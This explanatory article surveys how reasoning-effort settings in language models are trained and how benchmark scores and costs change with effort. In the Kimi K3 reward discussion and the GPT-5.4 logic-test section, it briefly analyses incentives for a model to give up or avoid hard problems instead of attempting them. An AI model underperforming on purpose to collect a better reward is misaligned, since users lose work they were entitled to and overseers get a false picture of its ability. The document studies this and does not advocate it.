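NVIDIA combined examples with rewards to train its open-weight Nemotron 3 family. The larger models offer regular reasoning, briefer reasoning, or none. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at its low setting, wrote the examples of briefer reasoning, which made up 2% of the fine-tuning examples. For the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used gpt-oss-120b at its medium setting, according to Raschka.

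Reinforcement learning then refined the mode. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), about 2.5% of the reinforcement learning prompts requested medium effort, and on those NVIDIA adjusted the reward for length. These prompts covered only mathematics, science and coding, but the effect carried over to many other tasks. It seems that a model can learn what an effort level means from a small share of its training and apply it widely. The medium mode used about 2.5 times fewer tokens than the regular one but was somewhat less accurate, and NVIDIA could adjust this trade-off by changing the reward settings.

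To train the medium-effort mode of its October 2026 model, NVIDIA used examples that Moonshot's Kimi K3 generated at low effort, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

OpenAI has not published the training details of gpt-oss. Raschka suspects that OpenAI combined fine-tuning examples with a reward that depended on the effort level.

### Specialists merged into one model

A single model that learns several effort levels at once has to balance them against each other. Some developers avoid this by training a separate model for each level and then merging what those models have learned.

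According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train three modes, each with a different length penalty and context window (the amount of text the model can handle at once). Non-think answers directly, Think High reasons in the usual way, and Think Max reasons for as long as it can. Think Max had the mildest length penalty and the longest window. Its system prompt also begins with an instruction to use maximum effort and take no shortcuts. Raschka points out that this instruction triggers behavior the model learned in training and wouldn't have the same effect on another model.

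DeepSeek combined its specialists through on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from one or more teachers. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with seven specialist teachers, describes the process. The student writes its own response to a prompt, and the teacher for that subject calculates the probability it would have given each token in the response. Training then makes the student more likely to write tokens to which the teacher gives a high probability and less likely to write the others. This step doesn't check whether the answer is correct, because the teachers were already trained using such checks.

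Distillation gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a reward for a correct answer gives it one number for the whole response. Feedback on every token suits effort levels well because a low-effort teacher assigns a high probability to the closing marker earlier than a max-effort teacher does, so the student can learn directly where to stop.

Moonshot used the most elaborate version of this approach for Kimi K3, which has low, high and max effort. According to Raschka's summary of the company's report, the researchers first estimated a token budget for each training problem. On simple tasks with checkable answers, a response within the budget earned 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was incorrect. A response over the budget earned −1, even if it was correct.

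That rule penalizes overrunning more heavily than being wrong. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success within the budget and a 40% chance of overrunning, its expected reward is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. A quick wrong answer earns 0, so the model would earn more by giving up. Moonshot set a separate budget for each problem, so harder problems may have had larger ones, which would make this situation less common than under a single budget for all problems.

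Moonshot first trained a max-effort specialist with a fairly generous budget, then lowered the budget to produce the high-effort and low-effort versions. It did this separately for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which made nine specialists. According to *Kimi K3*, in the newsletter arxiviq, the final distillation used a different teacher for each combination of task type and effort level. A coding task with a low-effort instruction would have the low-effort coding specialist as its teacher. This lets "low" mean something different for a coding agent, which has to run tests, than for a chatbot.

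DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash also ends its training with distillation, from more than 40 teacher models. By then DeepSeek had replaced the three modes with its scale from 1 to 100, so distillation can work with a continuous effort value.

### Stopping and prolonging reasoning by force

Software can also control the length of reasoning without relying on the model to follow an instruction. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) popularized this method, which they called budget forcing, in *s1*. They fine-tuned an open model on only 1,000 examples of reasoning. To cut its reasoning short, they inserted the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model moved on to its answer. To extend its reasoning, they replaced that marker with the word "Wait" when the model generated it. The model then often rechecked its work and sometimes corrected a mistake, but if they did this too many times, it began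 to repeat itself.

Several open models enforce a thinking budget by forced stopping. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes software that appends the closing marker when the reasoning reaches the user's budget, then lets the model continue. Qwen3's software does the same but also adds a short instruction to stop thinking. Alibaba didn't train Qwen3 to answer from unfinished reasoning, and reported that the ability emerged after the model had learned its two modes.

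*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes tests of a thinking budget on a model without such training. When the budget ran out, the software inserted the closing marker at the next line break, or after 500 more tokens if no line break came. The model often made up for the lost reasoning by writing a longer answer, so the budget saved fewer tokens than it appeared to. The model could also continue reasoning after the marker.

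NVIDIA addressed this by including interrupted reasoning in the training examples. It took complete responses, cut the reasoning off at random lengths and kept the original final answers. After this training, the model no longer wrote longer answers to compensate. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports truncating 3% of reasoning traces. For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used a short extra stage of training on the model's own responses and truncated the reasoning in 12% of them.

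If the model learned to imitate these examples in full, it would learn to stop reasoning at random moments. In its more recent models, NVIDIA therefore excludes the closing marker in these examples from what the model learns to write. The model still learns how to respond when someone else ends its reasoning, without learning to end it at that point itself.

The examples could still make the model too ready to give a confident answer when its budget runs out. The final answer in each example came from the complete reasoning, but the model sees only the first part, so it learns to state an answer that the visible reasoning hasn't reached. NVIDIA doesn't say in its reports whether this makes the model overconfident.

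Forcing a model to stop thinking can also improve its results. For *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), NVIDIA tested a small model with and without a thinking budget of about 13,000 tokens, limiting each response to 16,384 tokens in both cases. The budget raised the score on a visual mathematics test from 80.3 to 82.8 and on a video understanding test from 67.5 to 70.3. NVIDIA suggests that the budget helped by ending repetitive loops and needlessly long reasoning. Without it, a model stuck in a loop would reach the response limit before giving an answer.

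Researchers use the same technique to measure how much reasoning a model needs. In *Mid-Think* (2026), researchers let the model finish its reasoning, then keep only a set fraction of it and have the model answer from that. Repeating this with different fractions produces a curve of performance against the fraction kept, for a model that has no effort levels.

A curve made this way doesn't predict how a model would perform at low effort. An interrupted model has been reasoning as if it had a large token budget, and may have spent its first thousand tokens restating the problem or exploring an approach it would later abandon. A model given a low-effort instruction can choose a shorter method from the start. However, forced stopping makes it clear why the reasoning ended, whereas a model that stops early at low effort may have finished or may have stopped without finishing.

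### What the largest developers have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how they trained their GPT, Claude and Gemini models to follow effort settings. Claude models receive the level in the prompt, and Raschka assumes that GPT models do too, since gpt-oss does. That doesn't reveal how large the reward for a correct answer was at each level, or how large the penalty was for each token.

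The open recipes differ on these points, so they create different incentives on problems that the model can solve only with long reasoning. When a GPT, Claude or Gemini model stops early at low effort, the published documents don't show which of these incentives, if any, it learned from.

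## How much does performance improve as effort rises?

When DeepSeek raised the effort setting on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100, the model wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens, and its average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3%. The tests cover competition mathematics, science questions, programming and factual recall.

The gains varied a lot between tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the score on MathArena Apex 2025, a set of hard competition problems, rose 40.3 points, from 25.3% to 65.6%. A related set, the Apex 2025 Shortlist, gained 11.5 points. The programming test LiveCodeBench gained only 2.6 points and the science test GPQA Diamond 1.3, because the model already did well on both at low effort. The average gain over eight tests was 9.2 points, but more than half of the total gain came from Apex 2025. The other seven tests gained a little under 5 points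 each on average.

One way to compare sweeps that cover different ranges is to work out the gain per doubling of tokens:

gain per doubling = change in score / log₂(ratio of tokens)

The average score across the eight tests rose 9.2 points as responses became 2.5 times as long, or about 7 points per doubling of length (9.2 / log₂(2.5) = 9.2 / 1.32). On Apex, responses became 2.96 times as long, which is 1.57 doublings, and the score rose about 26 points per doubling. On GPQA Diamond, the score rose at most 1.3 points per doubling.

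The 7-point figure is an average, and performance rises faster at the lower end of the effort range. DeepSeek reports that effort values between 60 and 80 reach most of the maximum setting's accuracy with less than half the tokens.

Scores on agent tasks rose about as much as the average reasoning score. Between effort 25 and 100, the score rose from 66.0% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 82.4% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks. The last step up to 100 made trajectories 1.6 to 1.8 times as long but improved scores only marginally. Agent scores also rose less steadily than reasoning scores. When DeepSeek repeated both sweeps with three harnesses, trajectories got longer at every step, but in most cases the score leveled off or dipped partway through.

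### Why the curve looks straight and then bends

Developers often plot performance curves on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step to the right multiplies the tokens or the cost by the same factor. Anthropic's charts for Claude Fable 5.1 are of this kind, according to claudefa.st's *Claude Fable 5.1*, with one curve for each model running from low to max effort. If a curve is straight on such a chart, it follows the formula:

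score = a + b × log₂(tokens)

Here b is the gain per doubling. If the line is straight and b is 5, the next five points require twice as many extra tokens as the previous five.

A likely reason for the straight line is that a test contains problems of many different sizes. In the formula from the previous section, the chance of solving a problem after n tokens is 1 − exp(−n/τ), where τ measures its difficulty. Take an imaginary test of seven problems, with τ at 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on up to 64,000. Its expected score at each length is:

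| Tokens per problem | Expected score | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21% | |
| 2,000 | 33% | 12 points |
| 4,000 | 47% | 14 points |
| 8,000 | 60% | 13 points |
| 16,000 | 73% | 13 points |
| 32,000 | 84% | 11 points |
| 64,000 | 93% | 9 points |
| 128,000 | 98% | 5 points |
| 256,000 | 99.7% | 2 points |

For a while, the total score on this test rises by the same amount with each doubling of effort, because a harder problem comes within reach just as the score on an easier one stops improving. Scores on individual problems don't rise this steadily. The total rises more slowly once the test starts to run out of harder problems.

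Any such line has to flatten eventually because a score can't pass 100%. At 7 points per doubling, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would go from an average of 76.3% to 100% after 3.4 more doublings, or about ten times as many tokens. It would almost certainly fall short, because one of the eight tests, SimpleQA-Verified, asks for facts, and a model usually can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

DeepSeek's assumption that the benefit of further reasoning falls exponentially also implies a ceiling. If one more token after the first n raises the chance of solving a given problem by roughly a × exp(−n/s), the total increase can't exceed about a × s, however many tokens the model uses. The chance therefore approaches a limit, which may be well below 100%.

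A sweep of one model rarely covers a wide enough range of token counts to test the logarithmic description well. DeepSeek's sweep covers only 1.3 doublings in token count on average, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over so short a range. Using the slope to predict the effect of ten times as many tokens would be risky.

### Long data tasks

Most of the reasoning tests in DeepSeek's sweep consist of a question and a check of the answer. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tests whether effort also helps with long office work. It gives AI agents the records of a simulated food delivery company in New York, a database of 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. The 210 tasks include forecasting costs, banning fraudulent accounts and deciding where to cut a bonus budget. The agent has to take an action, and the grader scores the consequences using facts from the simulator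 that the agent can't see.

The table gives the average score out of 100 for 12 of the 14 models. The last column shows scores at xhigh for the GPT-6, Claude and Muse models and at the maximum setting for Kimi and DeepSeek. A dash means the model has no separate level for that column.

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh or maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
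| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.6 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 49.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19.5 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 14.2 | 17.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 15.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | – | 22.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21.6 | – | 20.5 | 25.4 |
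| Muse Spark 1.3 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 19.7 | 20.7 |

Every GPT-6 and Claude model in the table improved at every step, but the pattern of gains varied. Opus 5.5 gained 17.0 points from low to medium, then 5.9, then 4.0, showing the diminishing returns that most people expect. Sonnet 5.5 gained least at the first step, improving by 5.9 points, then 14.9, then 11.5. Someone who tried only low and medium on Sonnet 5.5 would have concluded that effort made little difference and missed most of the benefit. The researchers did not test the max level that these models also offer, so performance at that level is unknown.

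Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max scored highest at medium effort. The drops at higher levels are under 2 points, and Tomitsuka and colleagues ran each task only once at each level, so they treat the drops as noise. It's safer to say that these models stopped improving at medium than that they got worse.

Qwen's result may partly reflect its context window, which is shorter than the other models' and filled up in 65 runs. If most of those runs were at high effort, they would make up nearly a third of the 210 runs at that level, enough to hide a real gain. A run limit doesn't explain Gemini's result, because Gemini reached the 500-turn limit only 13 times across all effort levels. For models other than Qwen, the researchers suspect that the data returned in long runs with many tool calls obscures the objective. At their highest settings, Gemini averaged 197 model calls per task and Muse Spark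 250, while Opus 5.5 averaged 82 and scored more than twice as high as either.

The effect of raising effort on DeepSeek's model depends on the benchmark, so a single slope doesn't describe it well. In the company's sweep, raising the effort never lowered the score on any of the eight reasoning tests. On Argo-Bench, however, the model scored about a point lower at high than at low, and gained only at max.

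The table also can't show how much performance improves with each doubling of tokens, because raising effort by one level may multiply token use by quite different factors on two models.

### Solving longer versions of the same problem

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on one kind of problem at different sizes. They gave the model a shuffled list of statements about people in a line, such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked whether the person at one end was in front of the person at the other. Guessing would be right half the time. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 problems at each size. The model also answered a rewritten version of each problem, with the statements in a different order and some worded the other way round ("Bob is behind Amy").

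A separate set of problems had 2,048 people. The table gives the accuracy on the original and rewritten versions.

| Effort | 4 to 1,024 people: original / rewritten | 2,048 people: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% / 82.6% | 67.0% / 67.5% |
| Low | 97.7% / 96.9% | 64.5% / 53.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% / 98.8% | 85.0% / 61.5% |
| High | 99.9% / 99.4% | 94.0% / 65.0% |

On lists of up to 1,024 people, nearly all the benefit came from turning reasoning on. Going from low to high effort doubled the reasoning on the original problems from about 1,000 tokens to 2,000, but added an average of only 2.2 points. Higher effort mainly kept the model reliable on longer lists. With 1,024 people, the model gave the same answer to both versions of a problem only 78% of the time at low effort, but almost always did at medium and high effort.

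With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 was no longer reliable. At high effort, it got about a third of the rewritten problems wrong, even though it wrote more than 15,000 reasoning tokens on average and none of its answers was cut short. The length of the problems may not be the only cause, because Jiang and Zhai also changed the way they presented the statements in this set. The problems can also be solved with a shortcut, since the question is always about the two people at the ends of the line and a single statement about either of them is enough to answer it. The problems therefore test the ability to find one statement in a long text as much as the ability to follow a chain of steps.

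At low effort, the model did barely better than guessing on the rewritten problems with 2,048 people. It wrote only 910 reasoning tokens on them, compared with 3,623 on the originals. This could mean that the model had learned to avoid problems that need long reasoning, or that it mistook hard problems for easy ones.

The gain per doubling also varies widely for a single model applying a single rule. Between low and high effort, it was about 2 points on the original problems with up to 1,024 people, 14 points on the original problems with 2,048 people, and 3 points on the rewritten problems with 2,048 people.

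### Curves for the leading models

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improves most when effort rises from low to medium. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gives it 43 points at low effort on its Intelligence Index, 52 at medium, 55 at high, 55 at xhigh and 57 at max. On Argo-Bench, Astra also gained more from low to medium than from the next two steps together. A chart that Raschka discusses shows that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol also leveled off near the top of its effort range.

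Anthropic advises users to start Claude Fable 5.2 at high, its default, because that setting already provides most of the gain in capability. Above high, the gains vary by task, and max often adds little over xhigh. The Decoder noted in *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* that Claude Opus 5 sometimes did worse at max.

Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on Argo-Bench stopped rising at medium, its default effort level. One benchmark can't establish that medium is the best setting in general, but this result gives users with similar work no reason to pay for high.

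Developers tend to advertise scores measured at the highest effort levels. Unless it notes otherwise, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives each model's score at the highest effort available. For Fable 5.2 that is two levels above the default, so a user who never changes the setting should expect somewhat lower results on the same tests. The difference should be small where the model already achieves most of the gain at the "high" setting. It could be more than ten points for a model whose scores rise with effort the way Sonnet 5.5's do on Argo-Bench.

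### More effort or a larger model?

A user who needs better answers can raise the effort or switch to a larger model, which usually has a higher price per token. Raschka compared these options using Artificial Analysis results for the three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol. The models' curves of performance against cost overlap, so a smaller model at high effort can sometimes match a larger one at low effort. The exact shape of the curves depends on the test, and the cost reflects OpenAI's prices as well as the amount of computation.

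The overlap between models is limited on hard tasks. On Argo-Bench, GPT-6 Luna scored 15.0 at xhigh effort, below GPT-6 Sol's 19.5 at low. Sol scored 36.8 at xhigh, above GPT-6 Astra at low but well below Astra at medium.

Whether a smaller model with more reasoning is a better buy than a larger one depends on how much the extra reasoning raises its score. At OpenAI's prices, the smaller GPT-6 Sol can write five times as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra for the same money, or about 2.3 doublings. If each doubling added 7 points, as it did on average for DeepSeek's model, Sol would gain about 16 points. Astra would then be the better buy only if it led by more than 16 points when both models wrote the same number of tokens. On a test where each doubling adds 1 point, a lead of 3 points would be enough. This rough calculation leaves out input costs and the longer wait, which both count against the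 smaller model.

Higher effort seems to help less on medical questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on medical datasets, including both sizes of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss at low, medium and high effort. Higher effort improved results on nearly every dataset, but going from medium to high raised the larger gpt-oss model's win rate, a measure of how often it beats the other models, only from 0.577 to 0.587. The average win rate was 0.455 for small models, 0.502 for medium ones and 0.546 for large ones, so the gain from higher effort was about a fifth of the average gain from one size class to the next. The size classes contain models from different developers, so size may not explain all of the difference between them. But size may matter more here because many medical questions depend on knowledge, and a larger model can store more of it.

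Switching to a newer model can improve performance more than raising effort. On Argo-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at low effort scored 19.5, while Sonnet 5 at xhigh scored 17.4. GPT-6.1 Sol at medium did about as well as GPT-6 Sol at xhigh. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 at lower effort often outperforms earlier models at xhigh. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that even at medium effort, Fable 5 had the highest score of any frontier model on FrontierCode, a test of production-quality programming. A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* found that Opus 5 was 9 points more accurate than Opus 4.8 on hard financial modeling, averaged across effort levels, and took 60% less time.

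A newer, cheaper model can also be a bargain. GPT-6.1 Sol at xhigh cost $0.49 per task on Argo-Bench, excluding database charges, while Astra cost $2.71. Astra scored 2.3 points higher, but Tomitsuka and colleagues could not distinguish that difference from chance. Anthropic recommends comparing Claude Haiku 5.5 at xhigh and max with the larger Sonnet 5.5 before paying for those settings.

### What makes the slope steep or shallow

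**Starting score.** More effort can add little to a score that is already high. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, so a higher setting could add at most 2 points. More effort also helps little on problems that are far too hard for the model. In the formula used above, a doubling helps most on a problem that the model solves half the time, raising its chance of success from 50% to 75%.

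The score on MathArena Apex rose even faster than that formula allows. If every problem had the most favorable difficulty, using 2.96 times as many tokens would add about 38 points, whereas DeepSeek measured a gain of 40.3. The excess is small, and average token counts hide differences between problems. But it fits the idea that some problems need a minimum number of steps, because the score would then climb quickly once the model could take that many.

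Extra reasoning helps more when the model can detect its mistakes. In one Argo-Bench task, agents had to make a table comparing the effects of discount offers on members and non-members. Most agents determined membership from the dates on each customer's contract. Those dates are misleading because a member whose card payment fails loses the benefits after seven days, but the contract stays open for about two more weeks.

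Only three of the 47 combinations of model and effort level produced the right table: Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, all at xhigh. All three models failed at every lower level. The successful runs checked their lists of members against orders that had actually received a member benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol found 1,057 orders that its first rule attributed to members but that had received no benefit, so it started again. Opus 5.5 also ran a check at high effort, but that check could only reveal missing members, not former members included by mistake. Each model ran only once at each level, so luck may have played a part, but the higher setting seems to have led to a better check.

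**Information in the prompt.** More effort can't reliably make up for an ambiguous question. Another task asked how many orders the company had turned away because kitchens were full. All 47 runs failed, at every effort level, because they counted the wrong kind of refusal. When the researchers specified refusals by the delivery platform rather than the restaurant, 18 of 47 runs passed.

Adding a few sentences to the prompt about what the courier bonuses were for, and about an experiment recorded in the data, raised the average score on the task of cutting the bonus budget from 18.5 to 61.7. Raising the effort from low to xhigh improved Opus 5.5's score on the whole benchmark by 27 points. The comparison is loose because the first result comes from a single task and the second from 210, but a user with a disappointing result would probably do better to reread the prompt before raising the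 effort.

**Tools and harness.** The software around an agent, called the harness, can matter as much as the effort setting. DeepSeek ran its model at maximum effort in eight harness configurations, and its DeepSWE score ranged from 65.5% to 74.2%. That 8.7-point spread is slightly larger than the 8.2 points the model gained on the same test when DeepSeek raised the effort from 25 to 100. The gain from extra effort also varied across the three harnesses in which DeepSeek measured it. Scores rose least steeply with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With a minimal harness built by DeepSeek, the model started lowest and gained the most, but its token use also rose the most.

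**Context length.** Effort adds less when the difficulty lies in absorbing a long document. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, which gives models material they can't have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone system, and tests whether they can apply it. A model solves a task only if its answer meets all the grading criteria, which average about 17 per task. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% of the tasks at low effort and 23.7% at high.

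These were the leading models of late 2025, and newer ones may do better. More reasoning may have helped so little because a model that has overlooked a rule can reason at length without coming back to it. Even at high effort, 55% of GPT-5.1's failed answers ignored something in the document and 61% misapplied something, with many doing both. Dou and colleagues describe the effect of document length for five models, and all five did worse with longer documents at every effort level. GPT-5.2 gained almost nothing from higher effort on several kinds of task, and on some it solved fewer.

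## When does more effort add cost without adding success?

Average scores don't show how much of the extra work was necessary. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, therefore compared effort levels task by task. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and four open-weight models: GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. For each model and benchmark, they changed only the effort level, not the tasks, prompts or harness.

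Two of the study's four benchmarks, AIME 2026 (30 problems, ten attempts at each) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions, four attempts at each), check a single answer. The other two test agents on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. To save money, the researchers ran each agent task only once per effort level and left out the max level on the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The study still cost about $14,000.

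### Tasks lost at higher effort

On Terminal-Bench, each of the eight models failed some tasks at its highest effort level that it had solved at its lowest. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from high to xhigh, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

A rising total can hide such losses. Inkling solved 16 more GPQA questions at medium effort than at low. It solved 21 that it had missed at low effort, but failed all four medium-effort attempts on five that it had solved at low.

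Luck could explain many of these reversals, because a model doesn't always get the same result when it repeats a task at the same level. Suppose Sol had a 50% chance of passing each of 26 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks at both high and xhigh. About 13 results would then change between the two runs, some in each direction, which matches the 13 that did change. If gains and losses are equally likely, 13 changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to five 58% of the time.

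Sun and colleagues analyzed published results from DeepSWE, which include four runs of each of 113 software tasks at each effort level. They counted a task as lost only if at least one run solved it at the lower level and all four failed at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 when effort rose from high to xhigh.

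Even with four runs per effort level, results can differ by chance. If a model has a 25% chance of solving a task at both levels, at least one of four runs will succeed at the lower level 68% of the time, and all four will fail at the higher level 32% of the time. The task would therefore count as lost 22% of the time, even though effort made no difference. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reversals occur at rates comparable to chance. They don't claim that higher effort made the model less likely to solve the lost tasks.

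The reversals still show that a single failure at xhigh doesn't mean the model can't solve the task at low. But a solved task has a similar risk of failing when rerun at the same level, so most of these losses shouldn't be attributed to higher effort.

Some of this effect may also come from the limits on each run. Terminal-Bench has a time limit for each task, and on SWE-Bench Pro a run that cost more than $5 counted as a failure even if the repair worked. These limits stayed the same as effort rose, so longer and more expensive runs were more likely to exceed them.

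### Paying more for the same result

The evidence on cost is much clearer. For each model, Sun and colleagues compared the cost of each effort level on the tasks that the model solved at every level. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

Most increases were smaller. From low to xhigh on Terminal-Bench, the average cost of these tasks rose 2.5 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.0 times for Claude Sonnet 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Much of that increase came from input, because Sol's model calls per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4 and each call resent the growing conversation. On DeepSWE, cost also rose with each step up in effort for all five models that Sun and colleagues could compare.

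These results suggest that models at high effort don't reliably recognize easy tasks and finish them at low cost. On tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 could solve at low effort, running it at xhigh cost three times as much, even with adaptive thinking. Sun and colleagues say effort behaves more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget the model adjusts to the task.

Some of the extra money may have bought reliability, which one run per level can't measure. A task that the model solves 60% of the time at low and 95% at xhigh could easily appear among those solved at every level.

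Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 model calls at "none" and 5.4 at "low", and the "none" setting cost 4.6 times as much. Turning reasoning off saved the cost of reasoning tokens, but input cost rose from about $0.002 to $0.026 per task. With less planning in each call, Luna took more steps, and each step added to the text the next call had to process.

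On some tests, models also did better with hidden reasoning turned off than at low effort. Inkling solved 42.7% of Terminal-Bench tasks at the "none" setting, 31.5% at low and 37.1% at max. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% on AIME with thinking off and 72.3% at low. One possible reason is that a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible output instead, so turning hidden reasoning off may not give the least reasoning overall.

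Low effort can also use more tokens per solved task than higher effort when it fails often, because failed attempts use tokens too. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high.

At the top of the range, a small gain can cost a lot. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, an Anthropic guide, gives results for Claude Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model scored about 53% at low effort for $0.30 per question and about 61% at max for $2.23. The last step up to max added about half a point and raised the cost by 46%, or $0.70 per question. If that half point were real, each additional correct answer would have cost:

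$0.70 / 0.005 = $140

Martin notes that the gain was within the variation between runs, so the extra spending may not have improved results. Whether a higher price is worthwhile depends on the task. On the 50 hardest tasks of FrontierCode, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.5% at low effort for $5.35 per task and 30.9% at max effort for $19.00. Each additional success cost about $70, which could be a low price for a difficult piece of software.

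### When the average score falls

A fall in the average score over many questions is stronger evidence that more effort can hurt, because luck on individual questions tends to cancel out. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fall in a test of physical reasoning. The model sees seven images from inside a simulated apparatus and must work out which outside controls someone operated at each of six steps. An answer counts only if all six steps are right.

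Lin and colleagues gave the same 200 questions to two models at low and high effort. With high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% (31 correct answers) to 8.0% (16). Chance alone probably doesn't explain Gemini's drop.

It is less clear that the extra reasoning itself was responsible. Lin and colleagues kept each model's initial output limit the same at both levels, so longer reasoning could have left less room for the answer, although they made a further call to complete some answers. Gemini also scored 21.5% on the same questions in a separate run for their main comparison, higher than at either low or high effort. It may do best at an effort level in between, or its score may vary for other reasons.

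Sol's overall gain also varied by type of apparatus. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 100% on driven pendulums but fell from 70% to 50% on an apparatus that uses polarized light to show stress in a material. Each apparatus had only ten questions, so that fall amounts to two questions.

Other tests of recent models suggest that score drops at higher effort are the exception. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compared default and high effort on six models. High effort raised five models' scores by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On Argo-Bench, every GPT-6 and Claude model improved at every step from low to xhigh.

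The best-known evidence against higher effort is older and weaker than its usual summary suggests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 36 comparisons on tasks such as coding, web browsing and customer service. Its abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", but that majority includes ties. Accuracy was equal or lower in 21 comparisons and higher in the other 15.

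The settings were also modest by current standards. The three Claude models ran either at high effort, which meant a thinking budget of 4,096 tokens, or with no extended thinking. The fourth model, OpenAI's o4-mini, ran at low and high effort. The study shows that early reasoning models often gained nothing from more thinking on agent tasks, but not what happens between high and max effort on a model from late 2026.

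*Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* (Mühlbacher, 2026) reports similar results on web research tasks from FutureSearch, a company that builds research agents. From low to high effort, GPT-5's score fell from 49.6% to 48.1%, Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 49.9% to 47.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5's hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6, the newest of the four models, gained 1.9 points. The test had just over 150 tasks, too few to establish differences this small. Costs changed much more, with increases ranging from 47% for Opus 4.5 to a near tripling for Gemini.

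A single dip in an effort sweep is often weak evidence too. *SWE-Test* (2026), which tests how well models find software vulnerabilities, reports that GLM-5.1 improved with each increase in effort when it received feedback. Without feedback, its pass rate was 6.7% at low, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. The dip reflects a difference of only two successes, from four in 60 trials at low to two in 60 at medium, and high effort was clearly best in both conditions.

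### Why longer reasoning can hurt

For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, a pattern they called inverse scaling. Ordinary arithmetic benchmarks didn't produce it, so the researchers designed questions to exploit particular weaknesses.

In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and then asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning when the distraction was mathematical. In its written reasoning, it tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, and sometimes considered the simple answer before returning to the irrelevant details.

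OpenAI's o3 was better at ignoring irrelevant details but had trouble with questions that resembled famous puzzles. One question described the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models often tried to solve the paradox. Adding more distractions improved o3's accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

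Longer reasoning can also lead a model to replace a reasonable first answer with a plausible but wrong one. When Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades, the best predictor was hours spent studying. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Giving it examples of real students with their grades largely corrected the problem.

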